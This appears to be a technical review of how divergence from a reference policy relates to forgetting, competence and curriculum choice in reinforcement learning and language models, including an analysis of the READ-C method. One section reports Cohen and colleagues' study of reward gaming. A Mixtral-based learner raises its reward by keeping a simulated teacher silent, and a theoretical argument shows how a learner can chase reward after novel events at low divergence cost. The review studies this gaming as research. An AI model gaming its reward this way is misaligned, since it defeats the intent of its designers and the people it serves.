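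Goyal and colleagues subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so the agent departs from its default only when the extra reward outweighs this penalty. In practice, they measure the divergence on an internal code that carries information about the goal, because this is easier than calculating an average over all goals. They then freeze the part of the network that produces the code and use it to guide a new agent in larger mazes. The new agent gets a bonus for visiting each decision state, divided by the square root of the number of earlier visits to that state.

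After training in two-room mazes, the decision-state bonus led to success in 85% of five-room mazes. A curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for finding things it cannot predict, reached 54%, and a bonus based only on visit counts reached 0%. In three-room mazes, the decision-state bonus reached 90% and the other two each reached 95%, so its advantage appeared only in the harder mazes.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, train the default policy alongside the agent and choose what information to hide from the default. For a simulated four-legged robot, the default might receive the angles of the joints but not the location of the target, so it can learn how to walk but not where to go. The best default averages the agent's policies over situations that look the same without the hidden information, weighted by how often each occurs.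 Some information has to be hidden, because a default that receives all of it could copy the agent, and the divergence would be zero.

At the other extreme, the default gives all n actions equal probability. D(learner‖default) is then ln n minus the learner's policy entropy, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to giving an entropy bonus. When information is hidden from the default, the choice of what to hide determines which states have high divergence. Hiding the goal makes the divergence high at junctions, while hiding the camera image would make it high at obstacles. In Galashov and colleagues' experiments, learning a default sped up training considerably on some tasks.

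### The model before training

Developers often compare a language model with an earlier copy of itself. The divergence then measures how far training has moved the model from that copy. A model that starts out bad at a task has to diverge from the copy to become good at it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a link between drift and forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on something new. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some models with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same level of skill on the new task.

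Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the reason with a small test on images of handwritten digits and clothes. They first trained a network to classify both kinds of image. They then trained it only to decide whether digits were odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. They measured how much the network forgot about clothes and compared this with several measures of how much it had changed. Each figure below is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

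| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| D(initial‖trained), on the new task | 96% |
| D(trained‖initial), on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 34–58% |

The same curve explained 71% of the variation in the language models. The best predictor, D(initial‖trained), puts the reference first, as READ-C does, although the opposite order predicted nearly as well. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the completely correct answers that would change the network least. A network trained to imitate these answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the amount of change matters more than the training method.

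Equally correct policies can differ in how far they drift from the initial one. Suppose that any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4, and that the initial network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "2" and 0.2 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones. If it removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio of "4" to "2", their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and D(trained‖initial) is 0.22 nats. A network trained to match a supervised data set that always uses the label "2" would also be correct, but its divergence would be 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the correct policy with the lowest D(trained‖initial). Their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence in the opposite order, D(initial‖trained).

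Later tests found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less, but found a correlation of only 0.52 between D(initial‖trained) and forgetting. The next table shows its results for a one-billion-parameter language model. Each cell gives the drop in performance on other tasks, with the divergence in brackets.

| New task | Supplied answers | The model's own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
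|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 26.2% (61.1) | 6.9% (52.4) | 1.6% (2.6) |
| General knowledge | 28.9% (48.4) | 34.6% (39.3) | 0.3% (4.1) |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 24.2% (1,254.7) | 25.3% (796.7) | −0.6% (70.6) |

Within each task, reinforcement learning has by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. Between the two supervised methods, a higher divergence does not always mean more forgetting. Divergence is also a poor guide to forgetting when comparing different tasks. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss of performance, while one of the general-knowledge models had a divergence of 39.3 and lost over a third of its performance.

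*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another, BioASQ, though with only six results for each combination of model and task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a likely explanation for the mixed results. It proves that the divergence measured on an old task's text limits how much performance a model can lose on that task. Measuring it on the new task's text is enough only if the two kinds of text are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task because a large model has too many old tasks to check, so a low value does not guarantee that the model has kept a particular ability.

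### A teacher that is worse than the learner

A reference policy that is meant to be good may still be wrong. Suppose moving right is the best action in some state, but the teacher used as the reference moves right with probability 0.2 and down with probability 0.8. A learner that chooses each action half the time has a reference-to-learner divergence of 0.19 nats. If the learner improves and moves right 90% of the time, the divergence rises to 1.36 nats, which is a worse score.

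READ-C would then send the learner back to a state that it already handles better than the teacher. READ-C ends a stage of practice when the divergence has not fallen for ten episodes, so the learner would eventually move on, but the next state chosen could have the same problem.

A method based on imitation suffers more from a poor reference. Zhang and Cho note that the quality of their reference limits the quality of the learned driver, and suggest further training by reinforcement to surpass the reference. If the learner found a better line through a bend, the safety policy would hand control back to the reference. Comparing rewards can help identify such cases. If restarts from a high-divergence state show that the learner gets at least as much reward as the reference, their disagreement is not evidence that the learner made a mistake.

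### A learned reference in an unfamiliar situation

A reference that imitates a trusted policy can be reliable in familiar situations but unreliable elsewhere. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in agents penalized for diverging from a reference. In language-model training, the reference is typically a model that has learned to predict human writing, and the trusted policy it imitates is the people who wrote the text.

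A learned policy can have a small divergence from the imitation and a large one from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1% because it cannot rule the action out. D(people‖imitation) is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks accurate. A learner that matches the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people, D(learner‖people), is infinite.

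Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the trusted behaviour, and gives shorter programs more weight. If an event has never happened before, one explanation of the data is that people will go on behaving normally after it, and another is that they will start pursuing maximum reward after it. Both explanations fit all the data so far, so more data from before the event cannot distinguish them.

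The second program is longer, and if it needs Δ extra bits, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ. After the event, a learner can seek reward for any length of time with a total divergence of roughly Δ bits. This divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how carefully the people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues show happens extremely slowly.

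They also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral. A learner played a schoolteacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. The learner's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

The learner earned reward by keeping the schoolteacher silent. When the schoolteacher said nothing, the student often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up most of the relative entropy budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue, so further silence added almost no relative entropy. When another language model compared the conversations, Mixtral's originals beat the 10-nat learner's 85% of the time and the 20-nat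 learner's 89% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, a learner can always do something that the reference would do in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence, so the learner was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Longer conversations had at least as high a share of empty replies, even though the same total budget meant a lower average divergence per token, so a low average can hide a lasting change in behaviour. The experiment shows a learner exploiting a simple pattern that its reference did not rule out, but it does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

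The same weakness affects the divergence as a measurement. Suppose a teacher has never visited a state and gives four actions equal probability, while the learner correctly takes the best one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The reference-to-learner divergence is 2.08 nats. The score is high because the teacher lacks knowledge, yet READ-C would interpret it as the learner's uncertainty. (Its conversion of Q-values would make the number smaller, but it would not show which of the two agents was uninformed.)

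Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted policy gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. Suppose three models give two actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3). The cautious reference gives the actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves a probability of 0.2 for asking for help. In an unfamiliar state, the models might instead give (0.98, 0.02), (0.02, 0.98) and (0.5, 0.5), and the probability of asking for help would be 0.96.

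If the trusted policy is among the plausible models, the cautious reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy. A learner's divergence from the cautious reference is therefore at least as high as its divergence from the trusted policy, so limiting the first also limits the second. The exact method needs far too much computation to use. Cohen and colleagues say that a group of separately trained models may be a step towards the exact method, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in the group might miss the same possibility.

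READ-C could use a similar check by training several teachers and ignoring states in which they disagree. This would remove some high scores that occur because a teacher hasn't learned what to do in a state, but training each extra teacher would mean solving the target task again.

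## What does the divergence say about an agent's competence?

If the reference policy is sound, a low divergence limits how much return the learner can lose. This limit is often too loose to be useful, and it holds only if the divergence is averaged over the right states. A high divergence does not by itself show that the learner loses any return, because two policies can disagree completely about a choice that doesn't affect the return.

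### What a low divergence guarantees

Let P be the reference policy and L the learner's. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the reference makes every later choice. The learner's *shortfall* in a state is the expected return lost by letting it make one choice there instead of the reference:

shortfall(s) = Σ (P(a|s) − L(a|s)) Q(s, a)

The performance difference identity, a standard result in reinforcement learning, connects these single choices to the whole return:

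reference's return − learner's return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × shortfall(s)

As in the identity for agents with an entropy bonus, d(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s, with later steps counting less. The identity follows from comparing episodes in which the learner chooses the first k actions and the reference chooses the rest. When k = 0, the expected return is the reference's. Raising k by one lowers it by γᵏ times the learner's expected shortfall in the state reached after k steps. As k grows, the expected return approaches the learner's, and these reductions add up to the formula.

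The next step is to limit the shortfall. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is half the sum of |P(a) − L(a)|, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. At worst, all of it moves from the best action to the worst, so the shortfall is at most this distance times the range of Q-values in that state. Pinsker's inequality says that the distance is never more than √(D/2), with D in nats and in either direction. If ΔQ is the largest range of Q-values in any state, then

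reference's return − learner's return ≤ ΔQ/(1 − γ) × average of √(D/2)

The average is over the states the learner visits. If the reference is optimal, the left side is the learner's regret. Otherwise, the learner's regret is the left side plus the reference's regret.

In the square beside the pit in the small grid, the reference moves right 90% of the time and the learner 60%. If the reference takes the shortest route afterwards, the two Q-values are 6.2 and −10, so the learner's shortfall is 0.3 × 16.2 = 4.9 points per visit. The divergence of 0.226 nats gives an upper limit of 0.336 × 16.2 = 5.4 points, close to the actual shortfall.

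The limit is much looser for whole episodes. If the average divergence in Key-Lock is 0.01 nats, √(D/2) is at most 0.071 on average. In a square with the lock on one side and a pit on the other, the range of Q-values is 1,400 points. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, but episodes last at most 100 steps, so the discounted number of steps is at most 63. The maximum loss is therefore 0.071 × 1,400 × 63, or about 6,300 points. Even a learner that wandered for 99 steps and then fell into a pit would lose less than 2,300. To guarantee a loss below 15 points, or 1% of the rewards for the key and lock, the average divergence would have to be below 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

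The square root is one reason for this. For similar policies, the divergence is roughly a squared difference, so a hundredfold reduction in divergence tightens the guarantee only tenfold. The other reason is that the formula applies the largest range of Q-values to every state. Using each state's own range inside the average makes the guarantee much tighter. If every move but the best lost 36 points, as in an open stretch of Key-Lock, the same divergence would guarantee that the loss is at most 161 points.

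The guarantee also applies only when the divergence is computed from the probabilities with which the agents act. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, READ-C instead compares Q-values converted to probabilities. The teacher and learner with Q-values of (10, 9, 9, 9) and (9, 10, 9, 9) have a divergence of only 0.0007 nats, yet they almost always take different actions. A low READ-C score in such a task therefore guarantees nothing about the return.

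### Why the average must cover the learner's states

It is often easier to measure the divergence in states that the reference visits, for example from recordings of an expert. The identity has a version for this case:

reference's return − learner's return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d_P(s) × Σ (P(a|s) − L(a|s)) Q_L(s, a)

Here d_P(s) is the share of time the *reference* spends in each state, and Q_L is computed with the *learner* making every later choice. This makes the guarantee weaker. A good reference would usually recover from a mistake, so its Q-values are only slightly lower for the mistaken action. The learner may not recover, so the same mistake can ruin the rest of the episode.

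Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it spends on a path, in episodes of 100 steps. The reference never leaves the path, while the learner has a 1% chance of stepping off at each step. In every state the reference visits, the divergence is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats. A learner that steps straight back onto the path loses about 1 point per episode, while one that has never practised off the path and can't return loses about 37. The divergence on the reference's states is the same for both learners. But the second learner spends over a third of its steps off the path, and comparing it with the reference there would reveal the failure.

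Ross and Bagnell (2014) make the same distinction in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. They prove that learners trained on the states they reach themselves have a guarantee that weakens only in proportion to the length of the task. They note that learners trained only on an expert's recordings cannot have a similar guarantee.

READ-C measures the divergence on a sample drawn from every state the learner has visited so far, including states the current policy no longer reaches.

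### Why a high divergence guarantees nothing

Suppose two routes to the lock are equally good. The reference takes the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01, while the learner does the opposite. The divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 × 4.595 = 4.50 nats

The learner loses nothing, because both routes earn the same return.

In another square, one move is safe and the other leads into a pit. The reference makes the safe move with probability 0.99 and the learner with probability 0.90. The divergence is

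0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.07 nats

The learner falls into the pit on 10% of its visits instead of 1%. In Key-Lock, the agent loses 400 points for falling into a pit and 10 for taking a step, so the extra falls lose it an average of 0.09 × 390 = 35 points per visit. The pit also ends the episode, so the loss is larger when the agent could still have gained points. Ten squares from the lock, where a safe move is worth about 827 points, the average loss is 110 points per visit.

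A method that restarts training from the state with the highest divergence would choose the one with two good routes, whose score is over 60 times as high. The learner would practise a choice it already makes well and keep falling into the pit.

These figures apply to policies that output probabilities directly. If both agents had learned that the two routes were equally good, READ-C's conversion would give the routes equal probabilities. But it can still rank states wrongly because it scales each loss by the state's overall value, as the earlier Key-Lock examples showed.

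A high divergence is informative about competence when the value of each action is known. Suppose the reference always takes the best action, a*. The divergence is then −ln L(a*), so the learner takes some other action with probability 1 − e^(−D). On average, it loses at least this probability times the gap between the best and second-best actions each visit. That is at least half the gap at 0.69 nats and at least 99% of it at 4.6 nats. If two actions tie for best, as with the two routes, the gap is zero and even an infinite divergence can occur without any loss.

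### Weighting disagreement by what is at stake

One remedy is to give more weight to states in which the choice of action matters. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) studied teachers that could give a student only a limited amount of advice. It defined the importance of a state as the difference between the trained teacher's highest and lowest Q-value estimates for that state. This difference also appears in the regret bound.

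They compared four rules for giving advice. *Early advising* uses the whole budget at the start. *Importance advising* saves it for states above a chosen level of importance. *Mistake correcting* keeps that threshold but also has the student announce its action, and the teacher gives advice only if it would choose differently. In *predictive advising*, the student announces nothing, and the teacher predicts its action from its recent behaviour.

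In the video game Pac-Man, the teacher could give up to 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student both used a detailed description of the game, early advising was not significantly better than no advice, but importance advising was, and mistake correcting worked better still. The advantages were smaller in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

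These results support combining disagreement with importance, but Torrey and Taylor report no separate results for disagreement, so we can't tell how well it would have worked alone. They also tried ten importance levels for each teacher and reported the best. Early advising had no setting to adjust, so the comparison somewhat favours importance.

Importance can still be misleading when a state contains a terrible action that neither agent is likely to take. The following table adds a third state, with two equally good routes and a pit. The reference takes the first route with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.01, the learner has these two probabilities swapped, and each enters the pit with probability 0.01.

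| State | Divergence (nats) | Importance | Divergence × importance | Loss per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good routes | 4.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A safe move and a pit | 0.07 | 390 | 28 | 35 |
| Two good routes and a pit | 4.45 | 390 | 1,734 | 0 |

Weighting by importance removes the first false alarm but not the one in the last row because, as *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out, importance is calculated as if the student will take the worst action. The exact loss from a mistake depends on the Q-value of the action the student takes.

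READ-C's teacher variant could calculate this shortfall in tasks with a fixed list of actions, because it already has the teacher's Q-values and the learner's policy. It could then rank states by shortfall without using the divergence. In the parking task, the teacher's critic estimates only the value of each state, so the program would have to try actions and observe the resulting states. A remote teacher that returned only its chosen action would not provide enough information to calculate the shortfall, and neither would the predictor variant, which has no teacher for the target task.

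### Learning what each mistake costs

Ross and Bagnell train an imitator by taking into account how bad each mistake is. DAgger, the method that SafeDAgger extends, treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. In their example of a car learning to drive beside a cliff, DAgger could even learn to drive off the cliff, because after that the expert simply goes straight, which is easy to imitate.

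Their method, AggreVaTe, records the consequences of each action:

1. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment.
2. The program tries some action there.
3. The expert takes over until the end, and the program records the total cost from that action onwards.
4. The learner trains on all the records so far to choose actions with low expected cost.

The process then repeats with the new learner. An action that leaves the expert unable to avoid the cliff gets a very high cost, while a harmless difference in steering gets almost none. For a task of T steps, Ross and Bagnell prove that the final cost is at most

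expert's cost + T × (ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that shrinks with more rounds

The first error, ε_class, is the average extra cost per choice for the best policy the learner could represent. The second, ε_regret, is how far the learners trained in successive rounds fell short of that policy on average. The guarantee has the same form as the performance difference identity, with a number of steps multiplied by an average shortfall in the learner's own states. Because AggreVaTe estimates the shortfall directly, the guarantee contains neither a square root nor the range of Q-values.

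This approach requires someone to know or measure what happens when the expert takes over. In the simplest version, each run provides the cost of only one action in one state. The expert must also be able to continue from any state the learner reaches, which may be impractical or dangerous outside a simulator.

The expert's costs can also be too optimistic for a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. An expert can drive the short road, so its costs favor turning onto it. A learner that follows these costs but cannot steer well enough will eventually fall. The performance difference identity still gives the correct total loss, but it assigns the loss to the short road instead of the fork. Anyone using it to choose practice states would have the learner keep practicing on the short road, which it may never master, when it could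 have learned to take the safe one.

### Comparing returns instead of actions

Regret-based selection of training environments compares returns rather than action probabilities. It estimates how far the learner's return falls below the best possible return in each candidate environment, and trains the learner where the difference is largest. The best return is usually unknown, so a second agent's return can be used instead. An environment that no agent can solve then has an estimated regret of zero, whereas a method that chose the environment with the lowest return would keep selecting it.

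READ-C could run the reference and the learner from the same starting state and subtract one return from the other. The difference for the state with two good routes would be zero if both agents played equally well from there. This method needs no Q-values or action probabilities, but it must be possible to start both agents from any chosen state. READ-C already assumes this for the learner.

Estimating the learner's average return can take many runs. In the square ten steps from the lock, it falls into the pit on a tenth of its visits, and success and failure differ by about 1,227 points. Even if it plays perfectly otherwise, it would need about 85 runs to reduce the standard error of its average return to 40 points. Calculating a divergence, however, takes only one query to each network.

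Regret also includes every later mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 35-point loss ten steps ahead adds 32 points to the regret of the current state, even if the learner acts perfectly until then. High regret therefore identifies an episode worth practising, but not the choice that went wrong.

### A learner that is better than its reference

The divergence can rise when a learner improves on its reference, as the example of a poor teacher showed. The regret bound also limits how far the learner's return can be from the reference's in either direction, so a learner with a very low divergence in the states it visits cannot do much worse or much better than the reference. If the reference earns 60% of the best possible return, a learner with zero divergence also earns 60%.

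Learners can surpass their teachers. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, agents with a simple description of the game averaged 2,600 points, and agents with a more detailed one averaged 3,800. When the weaker agents taught the stronger ones, mistake correcting and predictive advising still sped up learning, and the students later outperformed their teachers. The teachers did best to use up their advice quickly, before the students overtook them.

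Unlike the divergence, the shortfall can be negative. In the example of the poor teacher, the reference moved right 20% of the time and the improved learner 90%. If moving right is worth 10 points more by the reference's own Q-values, the learner's shortfall is −7 points, which is a gain. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the same point about AggreVaTe, whose error ε_class can be negative if the learner can represent a policy better than the expert. DAgger defines its loss as the distance from the expert's action, so the learner can never count as better than the expert.

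Judging a better learner by single states can still be misleading. Suppose the reference takes ten steps to reach the lock, losing 10 points per step, and the learner has found a four-step shortcut. If the reference took over partway along the shortcut, it would turn back and take its usual route. Ignoring discounting, each of the learner's first three steps therefore has a shortfall of 20 points: 10 for the step itself and 10 for the extra step back. The fourth step reaches the lock from a state where the reference would have needed 13 steps, so it has a gain of 120 points. The total is 120 − 60 = 60 points, which is what the shortcut saves. This improvement shows up only in the sum or in a comparison of the two returns, because the learner's action looks worse than the reference's in three of the four states.

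### Does a lower divergence predict success in language models?

Language models allow a large-scale test of whether the model with the lowest divergence also solves the most problems. Developers train them on text from a trusted source and measure the cross-entropy, or log-loss, between the source and the model. For a fixed source, this equals the reference-to-learner divergence plus a constant.

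Suppose each problem has one correct answer, which the reference policy always gives. Model A gives the correct answer with probability 1 on 90% of the problems and with a tiny probability on the rest. Model B gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 on every problem.

| Model | Average divergence (nats) | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tiny probability of one in a million | 1.38 | 90% | 90% |
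| A, tiny probability of one in a billion | 2.07 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 1.61 | 20% | nearly 100% |

Making a negligible probability even smaller moves Model A from the lowest divergence to the highest, with practically no effect on how many problems it solves. Which model is better also depends on how many attempts are allowed, but the divergence is the same for any number of attempts.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for the number of attempts. For N attempts, the coverage profile is the share of the reference's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the reference's probability, so lower is better. With N = 100, Model A scores 10% in both versions and Model B scores zero. The divergence is the average of ln(P/L) over the reference's answers, while the coverage profile is how often ln(P/L) is at least ln N.

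In one test, small language models were trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had several valid paths, and the reference policy chose one by a rule about odd and even numbers, which was reversed in 10% of the graphs. Working out which version applied was too hard for the models. The divergence kept falling during training, but coverage improved only up to a point and then got worse as the models stopped following the rarer rule. Coverage predicted success within N attempts better than the divergence did when N was large.

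For example, suppose a model cannot tell the graphs apart and follows each rule half the time. Its divergence is 0.69 nats. Following the common rule 90% of the time instead lowers the divergence to 0.33 nats and raises first-attempt success from 50% to 82%. But success within eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 95.7%, because the model rarely tries the less common rule.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a low divergence guarantees good coverage:

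coverage profile ≤ D/ln(N/e), for N greater than e

With a divergence of 0.1 nats and 100 attempts, the model neglects at most 2.8% of the reference's answers. Above 3.6 nats, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Long answers easily pass this level because their divergence is a sum over tokens. In a second experiment, the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. The final divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. Most of the divergence came from a small share of graphs that were too hard to learn at any length. As with regret, a high divergence may mean little, even though a low one guarantees good coverage.

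Minimising log-loss does not always maximise success, even when a model gets only one attempt. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) constructs a class of models for which this happens on tasks where a program checks whether each answer is correct. The program accepts any correct answer, but log-loss also rewards a model for matching how often each one appears in the demonstrations. The divergence similarly penalises a learner for preferring a different route from the reference policy's, even if both are good. Adding a term based on the model's entropy gave better results than ordinary log-loss on mathematics and programming tasks.

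Log-loss can nevertheless be a good predictor when the reference data stay the same. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then with reinforcement learning. They varied the number of examples and how often each was repeated, and tested which measurement after the first stage best predicted the results of the second. The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

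| Measurement before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Log-loss on unseen solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Problems solved within 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Log-loss predicted the final order of the models much better than accuracy did, and nearly as well as the results of 64 attempts at every problem. Accuracy often kept rising when a model was trained repeatedly on the same solutions, but log-loss on unseen solutions eventually rose too, a sign that the model would gain less from reinforcement learning. These figures exclude a third model, Qwen3-4B, because the first stage of training made little difference to its final results.

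Kang and colleagues could not use log-loss to compare models trained on different sets of solutions. Each set had its own unseen examples, so the losses were not comparable, partly because log-loss includes the entropy of the solutions, which can differ between sets. The number of problems solved within 64 attempts remained usable, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for accuracy.

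A model's divergence from its original version may also help predict how much it can still learn. *PriFT* (2026) introduces a method of training on worked solutions that keeps the model much closer to its original version than a rival method, DFT, does. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen3-8B model trained with PriFT averaged 47.65% over 16 attempts per problem, 4.98 points more than the best alternative. DFT produced a stronger model than ordinary training on solutions did, but that model then gained less from reinforcement learning. The low divergence may not be the cause of PriFT's higher score, because PriFT also preserved more variety in the model's choice of tokens.

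## Does training where the divergence is highest help?

In the three small tasks that Satici and colleagues tested, agents trained with READ-C generally learned faster than agents without a curriculum. It is less clear that using the divergence caused the improvement. In Key-Lock, random starting points near the goal worked about as well. In both grid worlds, a rough prediction of the divergence worked slightly better than the divergence itself.

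### The training loop

READ-C alternates between scoring states and practising from them:

1. The learner trains on the target task from the usual start, for 50,000 steps in the teacher variant and 40,000 in the predictor variant. The program keeps a list of the distinct states it visits.
2. The program scores a sample of these states by their divergence.
3. It moves the start to the state with the highest score, or to a random state in the highest-scoring cluster. The rewards and the rules of the task stay the same.
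4. The learner practises from there until the divergence at that state has not fallen for ten episodes.
5. After four rounds of scoring and practice, the learner returns to the original start and trains until it has earned the highest total reward for ten episodes in a row.

The learner keeps its network and its store of past experience from one stage to the next. Initial training comes first because a new network's preferences are random, which would make the first scores meaningless. The length of this training seems unimportant, since Satici saw no significant difference between 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps.

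According to its pseudocode, the predictor variant repeats its 15,000 extra training steps before each of the four choices. Including the initial 40,000, it trains for 100,000 steps outside the practice stages, twice as many as the teacher variant.

The stopping rule is ambiguous and could mean either ten successive episodes without a drop in the divergence or ten episodes without a new lowest value. If the divergence has stopped improving and drifts up or down at random, the first condition would take about 2,000 episodes on average to be met, while the second would usually take a few dozen. Satici and colleagues also don't explain how the predictor variant checks the divergence after every episode, when each estimate needs two checkpoints thousands of steps apart.

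### Two distance filters

The state with the highest divergence may be far away or off any sensible route, so Satici and colleagues tested two filters that account for distance.

The *proximity* filter discards the 80% of regions furthest from a final state with a positive reward, such as the lock, then picks the remaining region with the highest divergence. Satici reasons that a learner near the goal soon gets a reward to learn from, while one far away may wander for a whole episode without useful feedback.

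The *max distance* filter labels a region high if its divergence is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and low if it is more than one standard deviation below. It then picks the high region that is furthest from its nearest low region. Satici argues that a learner will probably master a difficult region beside a familiar one without help. Such a region may also have a high divergence only because the best route never passes through it, in which case practice there would be wasted.

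The second argument is weaker, since a region far from everything the learner has learned may also be off the best route. The filter also fails whenever the standard deviation of the divergence exceeds its mean, because no region then counts as low and there is nothing to measure distance from. For example, if nine regions have a divergence of zero and a tenth has 0.30 nats, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.09. A low region would need a divergence below −0.06, which is impossible.

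The proximity filter doesn't have this problem, but it requires the goal's location, so any improvement may come from that information rather than from the divergence.

### Choosing practice by how much the policy changes

The main alternative in the experiments is a rule from Narvekar's *Curriculum Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that needs no reference policy. The learner attempts the target task, and the program records the states it passes through. The learner then trains briefly on each of several candidate practice tasks. For each candidate it solves, the program calculates the share of recorded states in which the learner's preferred action has changed. If practice changes the preferred action in 10 of 40 recorded states, the score is 0.25. The candidate with the highest score joins the curriculum if its score is above 0.1. If the learner solves none of the candidates, the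 program breaks them into simpler tasks or allows more training time.

This rule measures how much practice changes the learner's policy, whereas READ-C measures how far the policy still is from the reference. A state can have a high divergence but be too hard for the learner to make progress there. The policy-change rule would give no credit for practice that changed nothing, but it also gives credit for changes that make the policy worse. A task that taught the agent to walk left everywhere could get an excellent score. Narvekar therefore assumes that no candidate task harms performance on the target task, and later develops a method that doesn't need this assumption. Divergence from a sound reference could help detect such harm.

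Narvekar tested the rule on a 10 × 10 grid with a key, a lock and a six-square pit, using three agents with different sensors or moves. Each agent learned fastest with the curriculum made for it. For the most basic agent, the advantage over the alternatives was statistically significant for the first 12,292 steps, based on 500 runs per curve. Curricula of three randomly chosen tasks mostly just delayed learning.

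The rule is expensive because the learner has to try every candidate. Satici and colleagues gave their version 50,000 steps on the target task and 5,000 on each of 15 hand-made practice tasks, and did this for two curriculum steps. They calculate the overhead as

2 × (50,000 + 15 × 5,000) − 5,000 = 245,000 steps

Much of this comes from their settings. Narvekar's version started with 500 steps per task and added 500 whenever that was too few, although deep networks may well need more than the simpler learners in that study. The total also includes 100,000 steps of training on the target task. READ-C's learner does similar training at the beginning and keeps what it learns, but that training isn't counted as overhead. If the other method's learner also kept what it learned in those steps, its overhead would be 145,000 steps.

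### How the experiments were set up

Two of the three tasks, Key-Lock and Capture-the-Flag, are grid worlds. In Capture-the-Flag, the agent has to collect flags in an order it doesn't know beforehand. The first flag earns 10 points, each further one in sequence earns 10 more than the last, and every other move loses 10. In the third task, Parking, a car has to reach a randomly chosen space and face the right way. It loses points at each step in proportion to its distance from the goal.

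Satici and colleagues ran each method 25 times, gave all methods the same starting weights, and plotted average reward with 95% confidence intervals. In a later dissertation, Satici reported 100 runs for Key-Lock and Parking and left out Capture-the-Flag. The dissertation also describes a simplified version of the robot task Fetch-Push for training a predictor, but gives no READ-C results for that task.

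Satici and colleagues compared READ-C with three baselines: training on the target task alone, the policy-change rule, and a curriculum of random starts near the final states. The main learning curves for Capture-the-Flag and Parking include only the first. They did not test reverse curriculum generation, which begins beside the goal and gradually moves the start backwards, although they describe it as similar to READ-C.

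### Results in the three tasks

| Task | Compared with no curriculum | Teacher or predictor? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-Lock | Faster | Predictor slightly better | Similar to random starts near the goal |
| Capture-the-Flag | Predictor faster | Predictor better | Some variants rarely converged |
| Parking | Teacher better, predictor slightly better | Teacher better | Fewer runs converged than without a curriculum |

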